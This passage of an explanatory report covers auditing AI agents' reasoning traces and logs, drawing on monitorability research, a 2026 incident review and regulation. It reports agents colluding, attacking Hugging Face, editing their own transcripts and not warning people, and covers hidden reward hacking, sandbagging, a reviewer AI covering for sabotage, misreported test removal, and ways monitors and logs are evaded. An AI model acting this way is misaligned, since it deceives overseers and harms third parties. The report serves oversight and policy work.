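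The strongest evidence that trace length is not the explanation comes from a model that nobody had deliberately damaged. For a set of harmful requests, a monitor predicted from part of the trace whether the model's reply would be safe. The monitor's balanced accuracy rose from 64% to 75% (guessing scores 50%), even though the traces became about a tenth shorter.

The training also changed what the models did. Much of the coding model's improvement came from writing different traces that led it to correct programs, rather than from disclosing the same failures. Its traces also became somewhat more faithful. Before the training, it often described a general solution and then wrote a program that contained only the expected test results. Afterwards, its description matched its program more often. On the harmful requests, however, cutting the traces gave no sign that they influenced the replies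 more than before.

All the models worked on short tasks. Training an agent this way would require scoring alternative continuations at many steps, which would take a lot of compute, and Anwar and colleagues leave that to later work. It is also unknown whether the gains would persist after other kinds of further training.

### Rewarding traces for looking good

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can have the opposite effect. When training scores only the final answer, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look respectable. When the score also depends on how the reasoning looks, the model can raise it either by reasoning better or by writing less about anything that would lower the score, and the score does not show which of these happened.

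Google observed the second outcome in a small experimental run, according to its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The model sometimes committed reward hacks, exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. The share of hacks with no mention in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end, although signs of hacking in the solutions had become more common. In a comparable run where the scoring no longer took the trace into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Google did not release the model, and one run cannot show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

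The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same parameters produce the trace and the final answer, so training the answers to please people may also affect the traces. They leave open whether developers should train on traces directly, because the safety gained by guiding a model's reasoning might outweigh the loss of monitorability. But an auditor who learns that a developer rewarded well-presented traces should give less weight to a clean trace.

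The same applies to plans, lists of assumptions and statements of confidence. If a company trained its migration agent to keep a neat audit record, the agent might learn to leave out the doubtful entries that an auditor most needs.

### Whether traces will stay informative

In May 2026, Taylor and colleagues reported on interviews about the future of AI oversight with 25 experts from AI companies, government, charities and universities. They judged traces to be the most informative source for monitoring at the time, but at significant risk of becoming less so. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, and works best when a harmful action is obvious from the log. Methods that read a model's internals were promising but not ready to replace the other sources. Across all sources, Taylor and colleagues identified more than twenty ways oversight could get worse. Any one of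 them might not happen, and the experts disagreed about some, including whether future models will do most of their reasoning outside text.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, published that March, offered some reassurance by finding that leading models had little control over what their traces contained. Cheng later noted that Gemini 3.1 Pro had much more of this control than other models, which nobody knew when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released because the test did not yet exist.

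The debate intensified with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes safety researchers' concern in September that the model did less of its reasoning in visible text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and Korbak's co-author on the 2025 paper, warned against a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) examined what affects a model's ability to reason without writing and to control its trace. Models that predict text better before any further training can also solve more without writing, and some architecture changes increase this ability. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, can increase its control over its trace, as can training on text that other models wrote. Neither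 ability proves that a model is hiding anything, and the researchers call them imperfect measures, but they expect traces to become less useful for monitoring as models improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) adds that Astra reportedly passes information through the same layers more than once. If so, it can carry out longer chains of steps before it has to write anything down, which weakens the argument that hard reasoning must appear in the text.

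AISI had meanwhile tested new models before release to track the properties that its May report relied on. In December, Taylor and colleagues reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. The clearest measure is the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, earlier models could at best solve problems that would take a strong competition student about six minutes, while Astra solved some that would take about 40.

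In the tests, recent models were also better at controlling their traces when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over very long traces. AISI gave no figures for how often models control their traces in ordinary use. It still considered monitoring useful, but saw no sign that the trend would reverse by itself.

Few decisions in the migration would take a person 40 minutes of thought. Deciding whether a row count is good enough, or whether to delete before five o'clock, may take only seconds. Mathematics problems are an imperfect guide to such decisions, but an auditor can no longer assume that a model had to write down its reasons to make a decision.

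## Reading very large records and trusting them

Even when an agent writes down its real reasons, an auditor has to find them in the record and know that the agent has not changed the record. One person could read the record of the migration, with its hundred or so commands, in an afternoon, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing left a record that would take one person decades to read.

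### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of text, called a flag, as proof. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages and worked together on ways to cheat the scorer. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

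Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits that study AI risks, investigated AI agents' behavior while working at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's raw reasoning and actions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, put the transcripts alone at about 10,000 novels' worth of text. A person reading a novel a day would need about 27 years to read that much.

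The investigators had six days over three visits. They gave most of the reading to AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used roughly $400,000 of credits from OpenAI. The investigators took no other payment.

### What the traces established

A log of actions would have shown that agents broke into Hugging Face, but not why. An obvious guess is that they wanted the answers to their tasks. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026), which cites accounts that OpenAI and Hugging Face published in July, describes the attack as a search for solutions to the benchmark.

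The traces pointed to another motive. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not built such a check.

A trace can leave out what really drove a decision, but the agents' behaviour also fits this account. Agents that could already produce the flags had little use for stolen answers, and many of their messages and experiments concerned the scorer. The investigators could not test the explanation by rerunning the agents with altered instructions, because OpenAI had deactivated the model that about 95% of them ran on.

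The traces also showed that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway, partly to help the other agents. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents briefly considered warning a person, but none did.

### What was missing from the records

At first the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the agents behind only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated the coverage at roughly 30%.

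OpenAI then ran a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a probable writer for six more.

The investigators learned only from the fuller set that agents had succeeded in altering their own transcripts, and that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a project stage, was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work.

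Some gaps remained:

- Most transcripts lacked some activity, partly because resets of the agents' machines had wiped recent entries. The set covers a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.
- The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them.
- OpenAI set the dates to investigate, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of its own systems.
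- OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it limited word-for-word quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators state that, except where they say otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for it.

### How the investigators checked their AI analysts

The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, and some of it was wrong. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice the omission for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

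The analysts also tended to take the side of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description. The analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analyst review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the agent had approval "from the board", meaning the other agents on the message board. Albergotti compared this to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the job.

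GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents under investigation. The investigators found no case of an analyst lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed one.

They checked the analysts' work in several ways.

| What they checked | How | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the transcripts were complete | Tracing 100 random messages to their writers | 93 traced to the exact action |
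| Estimated times | Hiding a known time and estimating it from the others, about 139,000 times | Half the errors were under about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours |
| Estimated times | Comparing 20 of them with exact times from OpenAI | Correct to within a few minutes |
| Sorting of messages by purpose | Inspecting the categories | The analysts confused two of them, so the investigators merged the two |
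| Accounts of what agents did and why | Reading selected passages and some random ones | Several errors found, but too much material to check it all |

The checks on completeness and times are the most convincing, because they compare the analysts' work with something the analysts did not write. The investigators had nothing similar for checking claims about an agent's motives or how deceptive it had been. The counts and the timeline therefore deserve more trust than the anecdotes, many of which the investigators could not verify by reading the full context. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but nobody could have read that much in six days.

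### Records that the agents had altered

The agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so those parts did not show what the agents had actually done. All the alterations the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the search behind this figure missed several cases that the investigators knew about from other evidence. More skilful alterations would also have been harder to find.

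An action log loses its advantage over the agent's own account if the agent can change the log or control what goes into it. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR after the investigation, Rein (2026) therefore recommends treating an agent's transcripts, reasoning and other outputs as untrusted input, a computer security term for data handled as though an attacker might have written it. Rein also recommends treating the systems that record and display this material as critical to security.

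In general, a system that the agent cannot change should write and keep the records. In the migration, the company could send each entry in the database server's log, as soon as it is written, to a machine the agent cannot access. The log kept there should accept only additions, as in TRACE.

The July incident supports this advice. Agents often edited log files they could reach, but those edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a different system had recorded them. The message board was less well protected, because agents had gained administrator access to the systems it ran on before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out.

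Secure storage does not help if an entry was already false when it was stored, so the auditor still has to compare the agent's transcript with a record from an independent system, such as the database server's own log.

### What 300 clean passages show

An auditor who cannot read a whole record can read a random sample of its passages. Suppose the auditor reads 300 and finds no fault. If 1% of all the passages were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 sound ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%. In general, when a sample of *n* passages contains no fault, the 95% upper limit on the fault rate is about 3/*n*.

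In a record of 100,000 passages, a rate of 1% would still mean 1,000 faults. If the record contains only one fault, such as the decision to delete the original database before anyone has verified the copy, a sample of 300 passages has a 0.3% chance of including it. An auditor should read every irreversible step, along with the evidence for it, and sample the rest.

The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises every fault. A reader who notices only four in five faults cannot set the limit below about 1.25%. Because errors tend to cluster, 300 passages from a few agents give an auditor less information than 300 passages from 300 agents.

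Sampling works best for questions about proportions. The investigators needed only 15 messages about Hugging Face to see that most of the relevant transcripts were missing.

Random audits might also discourage misconduct. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, analyse a mathematical model of an agent that can break a rule and then spend resources to hide the violation. In the model, even rare audits deter every type of agent if the evidence survives attempts to hide it, the agent cannot find out beforehand whether an audit is coming, and the penalty can be as large as necessary. If an agent gains more by breaking the rule than it must spend to erase the evidence, no penalty or frequency of audits will deter every type. Stricter auditing can also lower the share of violators caught, because the agents that still break the rule hide it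 more carefully.

Gans and Holden apply this to the July incident. The main evidence survived, but the scoring method was fixed in advance, so the agents could gain by learning about it. The worst penalty they expected was losing credit for the task, which an agent with an impossible task would not have earned anyway. How far the model applies to real agents depends on whether penalties change what they do, which Gans and Holden do not assume. An auditor can easily meet one of their conditions by choosing the sample only after the run is over and the records are secure.

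### How well AI auditors detect misconduct

Most companies will have to use AI to read their agents' records, as METR and Redwood Research did. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, measured how well this works on METR transcripts that people had already labelled. They tested five models as auditors, including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. Two others, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused the task when given the same prompt.

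The best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do, at a threshold where they wrongly flagged 5% of innocent transcripts. All the auditors caught a case of reward hacking in which OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that every answer passed, and said so in its reasoning. The sandbagging cases were mostly artificial, usually made by telling a model to sabotage its task and then cutting that instruction out of its reasoning, so the 80% figure may not hold for sandbagging that arises by itself.

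A false-alarm rate of 5% is a serious problem when misconduct is rare. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding-agent sessions and found that about 2% contained a severe case of an agent misrepresenting its success. In one session, an agent said it had converted a set of tests, but its reasoning shows that it had removed one that kept failing.

Suppose an auditor with the error rates above looked for such cases in 8,600 sessions:

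- About 172 sessions would contain one. The auditor would catch 138 and miss 34.
- It would also flag about 421 of the other 8,428 sessions.
- Three out of four flags would be false alarms.

A person would then have to review 559 sessions, and 34 severe cases would still get through. But the same auditor could give a good estimate of how common the problem is. It flags 6.5% of the sessions, and its error rates are known, so:

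true rate = (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 2%

This fits Hall and Thompson's conclusion that AI auditors are very useful for measuring how common misconduct is, but not where it is important to catch nearly every case. The estimate depends on the error rates being right for these records. If the auditor's false-alarm rate on these sessions were 4% instead of 5%, the estimated rate of misconduct from the same number of flags would be 3.3%.

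Training can improve auditors, but it can also give them the opposite bias to the one METR and Redwood Research saw. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to question other models and uncover hidden behaviour. When they scored each investigation alone, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. They got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and they had to include models with no hidden behaviour to keep false alarms low.

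Adding a second auditor helps only if it is likely to notice what the first one missed. DeBardeleben describes an Anthropic simulation in which an agent sabotaged a training run it objected to. The AI judge that reviewed the agent's trace shared the objection and did not report the sabotage. DeBardeleben recommends giving the reviewer a different task from the agent's, or its own source of information. He also warns that models from different developers may still share blind spots because they learned from similar material.

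### Drift that no single step reveals

An auditor can approve every step of a run and still miss a problem that builds up gradually. In DeBardeleben's main example, an agent has to rescue a physics simulation that keeps failing. It could loosen a numerical tolerance or drop a diagnostic test, but a change that lets the job finish might also hide the sign that the physics has gone wrong. Over a long series of such changes, an agent can gain authority while people lose the ability to see what it is doing.

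Suppose a reviewer accepts any change to a tolerance that is within 10% of the previous value. After ten accepted changes, the tolerance could be 2.6 times its original value, which the reviewer would have rejected as a single change. Random sampling would not catch this drift, because each sampled change would look acceptable.

The migration agent might ask for permission to read the old server, then to correct some timestamps on it, then to restart it. It might also turn off a log that was slowing down the copying. It could give a fair reason for each step, but by the end it would be able to change anything on the server, and the company would have a less complete record of what it did.

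The remedy is to compare the current state with the starting state as well as with the previous step. At regular intervals, the auditor can list which permissions the agent holds, which checks still run, and which of its actions the company could still undo. DeBardeleben calls this long-horizon auditing and proposes that a system separate from the agent do it, but reports no test of it.

### Whether reading a trace improves people's judgement

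A person often has to decide whether to believe a result. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether seeing the model's reasoning helps. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with answers from DeepSeek R1. Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. The study had five groups of 25 people, and each group saw different material with the answers.

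| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| The full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| A summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, but the figures only partly support this. People who saw the full trace accepted far more of the right answers and only slightly more of the wrong ones, so the trace seems to have carried some information. But it did not help them reject wrong answers, which is an auditor's main concern. Only the arguments for and against reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by more than about one percentage point. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so even that difference could be due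 to chance.

The layout of a trace also affects how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, gave 50 people reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats, some of it with a single planted error. People preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but they were better at finding the errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they raised more false alarms about correct reasoning, and they often trusted an answer highly but were reluctant to check it. A planning trace may therefore make auditors feel better informed than they are. The traces averaged about four steps, so the effect on someone reading a record of hundreds of steps is unknown.

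Raw traces can also be hard to follow. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found correct traces generated by an ordinary program easier to interpret than DeepSeek R1's traces or summaries of them.

The most helpful material may depend on how much the reader already knows. In Palod and colleagues' study, traces and summaries were most useful to people familiar with the problem, while those who could not have solved it did best with arguments on both sides. An auditor who could not have carried out the migration might therefore ask one AI reviewer to argue that the deletion was justified and another to argue that it was not, then check the log entries each cites.

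## What laws, standards and developers require

Reviewers need logs to check, and the best-known legal duty to keep them is in the EU's AI Act. Many of the Act's duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, such as identifying people by their faces or screening job applicants. An agent that migrates a customer database probably wouldn't count, even if a mistake could do a lot of damage.

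### The EU AI Act compared with the three records

*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events that help the provider and the user monitor it. Only remote biometric identification, such as searching for a face in a crowd, has a list of minimum fields: the times of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

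The European Commission's *Article 13* requires providers of high-risk systems to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, and how to collect and interpret the logs. Where applicable, the instructions must also describe what the system can provide to help explain its output.

Neither article names plans, assumptions or confidence in individual decisions. The table shows the closest requirements.

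| Record | Closest requirement | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Events relevant to risk (Article 12) | Goals, rejected alternatives and expected results |
| Assumptions | Circumstances that may affect accuracy (Article 13) | What the agent took for granted in a particular run |
| Uncertainty | The system's tested accuracy (Article 13) | How sure the agent was of a particular claim |

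For example, a provider might warn that copying from a live database can lose changes. The company would then know about the general risk, but not that its agent had assumed nobody would edit a record that morning.

The phrase "events relevant for" identifying risk is broad, and a regulator could read it to include a change of plan before a deletion. The Commission must issue guidelines on applying these articles, which could settle the question. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls already fall short of Article 12 when people and AI work together. Many serious failures happen because people were confused about who was responsible for what, or because nobody exercised oversight, and such logs may not show either problem.

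The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from 2 August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems listed by use in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to those connected with the regulated products in Annex I. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* shows the new dates, but many web pages, including some about compliance, still give the old one. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

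The same regulation gives the Commission's AI Office new powers over the systems it supervises directly. The Office can order a company to explain a system, give access to it, and keep the data and documents needed to assess compliance. It can also appoint independent auditors and fine companies that supply misleading information. These powers are useful after something goes wrong, but an order to keep documents can't recover a plan that nobody recorded. An explanation written for the Office would also have the weakness of any account written after the outcome is known.

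### Financial regulators

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) applies its existing rules to AI and has said it will not write AI-specific ones. After a parliamentary committee asked for practical guidance, the FCA published examples of good and poor practice in October, in *AI in financial services* (2026). LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which carries a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the examples mainly cover the treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. It advises firms to be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations, so a bank might keep its agents' plans as evidence even without a specific duty to do so.

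Two more publications followed in November. The first, from the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority, recommends cybersecurity practices. Financial News (2026) reports in *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* that the practices are not binding and were recommended because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and an attack. The second, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), sets out expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy agents. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA stressed transparent communication. A clear notice may help a customer decide whether to use an agent, but an auditor needs to know what the agent did and why.

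The US Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 governs how broker-dealers keep their business records. Those records would help an auditor establish what a firm ordered or told a client, but the rule isn't about recording an AI system's reasoning.

### A draft standard for records that nobody can quietly change

*Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) cites Rule 17a-4 among the rules that create demand for trustworthy records of automated decisions. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is not an IETF standard. It is meant to start discussion of whether the IETF should work on the subject, and it expires on 22 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

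Kamimura's concern is that the company under audit usually controls its own logs. It could delete an embarrassing entry, and the remaining entries would still look genuine. The draft's main remedy is a Merkle tree, which works as follows:

1. A program computes a hash of each record.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until only one hash, the root, remains.
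3. It sends the root to an outside party at regular intervals.

Changing any record would change the root, so the root would no longer match the outside party's copy. An auditor can confirm that a record belongs to the log without reading the whole log. For 100,000 records, this takes about 17 other hashes, because halving 100,000 about 17 times leaves one. A second kind of proof shows that today's log contains yesterday's log unchanged.

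Kamimura presents this as a way to prove that a log is complete, but the tree covers only records that entered it. If the migration agent bypassed the recorder by opening a second connection to the old server, the commands it sent over that connection would have no hashes. Sequence numbers wouldn't reveal the gap either, because the recorder wouldn't have numbered those commands.

The draft also doesn't cover whether a system's decisions are correct. It calls for records of who decided what, when, why and from which inputs, and leaves the detailed fields to separate profiles for each industry. A profile could require systems to record assumptions and confidence, but the cryptography would protect the recorded assumptions whether or not they were true.

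It also gives the old date of 2 August 2026 and says Article 12 requires tamper-evident storage, a minimum retention period of six months and records of human overrides. Article 12 contains none of these as general duties. Its closest requirement is to identify the people who verify biometric matches.

### What investigators need after an incident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields, which treat an accident as the result of a chain of causes. For agents, an investigator has to distinguish between causes in the system's design, the context in which it worked, and errors in how it understood the situation or made decisions. The table applies these causes to a failed migration.

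| Type of cause | Example | What an investigator would need |
|---|---|---|
| System | The program around the model cut off long error messages | Documentation of the system and access to test it |
| Context | The agent's account had permission to delete data before anyone approved it | Information about the tools and their permissions |
| Cognitive error | The agent took equal row counts to mean equal data | The activity log, including the reasoning trace |

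Plans, assumptions and confidence help mainly with the last row. If the program around the model cut off an error message, the agent might record that the copying had succeeded and state high confidence. Nothing in its trace would explain the mistake, so an investigator who saw only the trace could blame the model for a fault in the program.

Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should include in its first incident report from what it should keep and give to investigators on request. They point out that public incident databases rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as reasoning traces. Investigators also need a way to check that they have received everything, because a company's first selection may be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in the July 2026 inquiry.

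### What developers disclose

Users of leading models may see the full reasoning trace, a summary or only the answer. Chen and colleagues, for example, could read the full traces of DeepSeek and Qwen models but only summaries from GPT-5 and the Claude models. Access differs partly because anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can see every token it writes, so its developer cannot hide the trace.

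Developers have several reasons to withhold raw traces. OpenAI withheld those of o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in 2024. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and its wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. A competitor could train a model on the worked steps that traces contain. Traces can also contain personal data from a user's files or browsing, or dangerous details that the model left out of its answer.

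*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) objected that OpenAI's o3 usually showed people only a "sanitized summary". It argued that this was a decision about whether users and outside auditors could understand the system, not just a technical choice.

The developers' reasons count more against publishing traces than against keeping them or showing them to an auditor in confidence. OpenAI chose to give the July investigators raw traces, but an ordinary customer can't expect the same access. If the company in the migration receives only summaries, it cannot keep the raw trace, so a law that required only that company to keep the trace would not preserve it.

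### The dispute over a mandate

*Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, argues that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that progress in capabilities must not come at the expense of scrutiny. It opens with incidents from 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked the software service RubyGems in May, before the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's agents ran commands on outside servers and sent a false tip to the police. Google's Gemini escaped from a test environment and hacked several companies.

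The July investigation gives this argument some support, because the traces showed that the agents knew the attack was outside their task. When a person causes harm, courts often consider what they knew and intended, and an action log alone may not show this for an agent. But a law requiring developers to keep traces would not be enough to preserve scrutiny, because a developer could keep complete traces that no longer revealed much about the model's reasoning.

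*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, by Delaney, Guest and Araujo, emphasises prevention. A monitor that finds a worrying intention in the trace can stop the agent before it acts. For this, someone has to read the trace during the run, while accountability afterwards only requires keeping it.

A year before Winter's article, the industry body UK Finance (2025) opposed early rules for agents. It argued that regulators should first understand the technology, with help from industry, and then address specific points of real uncertainty in proportion to the risk. Otherwise, it warned, they could delay useful products. This is a reason to begin with a narrow duty, but waiting also has a drawback, since a later rule can't recover records of earlier incidents.

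A more serious objection is that a required record can become a formality. Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from the plans they declared, so requiring a plan would not ensure that the agent followed it. A full record may also give false assurance. In a study by Palod and colleagues, seeing the full reasoning did not help people reject wrong answers. If developers trained models to produce records that pleased inspectors, the records could become even less informative.

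Records also cost money to protect and to have people review, though storing the text is cheap. A complete trace of the migration might include secrets such as customers' addresses and the old server's password.

Other proposals put more weight on what agents do. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. Winter and O'Keefe both worked on that paper, and the two proposals can complement each other because someone still has to check whether an agent obeyed. In finance, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board considered overall accountability more important than having a person check the AI's work. A firm that is accountable for the result has a reason to find the controls that work best.

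In the migration, a server limit that blocked the deletion of any database without a tested backup would protect the data better than any record of the agent's reasoning. But developers can set such limits only for dangers they have foreseen, and an outcome can be tested only while there is something to compare it with. The case for requiring a record is therefore strongest where an action destroys the evidence of whether it was justified, or where responsibility depends on what the agent had been told.

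### What a workable duty would specify

A workable duty would cover a few decisions instead of the whole run. It could apply to actions that are hard to reverse, such as deletions, payments and changes to permissions. The tool should trigger the requirement, because an agent could misjudge which of its actions were important. In the migration, which took about a hundred commands, this would mean one record for the deletion and perhaps another for the switch.

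The record for the deletion might contain:

- **Action:** delete the customer database from the old server.
- **Plan:** plan 2, step 4.
- **Evidence:** checksums match for every table, with links to the log entries.
- **Assumptions:** nobody has changed a record on the old server since the comparison (checked); last night's backup is intact (not checked).
- **Confidence that the new database holds all customer data:** 0.97.
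- **Approval:** the manager's name and the time.

The program around the model should require these entries before running the command, and should add the timestamp itself. It must accept "not checked" as an answer, because an agent that can proceed only by writing "checked" may write it without checking. Here, the manager would see from the entry that the backup needs testing before they approve the deletion.

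The company should store the record where the agent can't change it, and send its hash to an outside party. If only the developer can see the raw trace, the developer should keep it under seal and release it to an investigator under agreed conditions. The retention period should depend on how long faults such as a missing address usually take to appear. If the developer deletes the trace after a month and the company takes three months to notice the fault, investigators won't have the trace.

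The regulator should also test whether the record helps. It could run migrations on test databases, plant faults in some of the runs, and give one group of auditors the action log alone and another the log with the record. If the first group finds 60% of the faults and the second 75%, the test would need about 150 faulty runs per group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. It would also need runs without faults, to count false alarms. A licensing statement could set out what the results allow the regulator to claim.

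The same test could compare shorter and longer versions of the record. If auditors did just as well without the confidence figure, for example, the regulator could drop that field. The regulator would need to repeat the test for new models, since a field that helped auditors find faults in one model's work might be of little help with the next.
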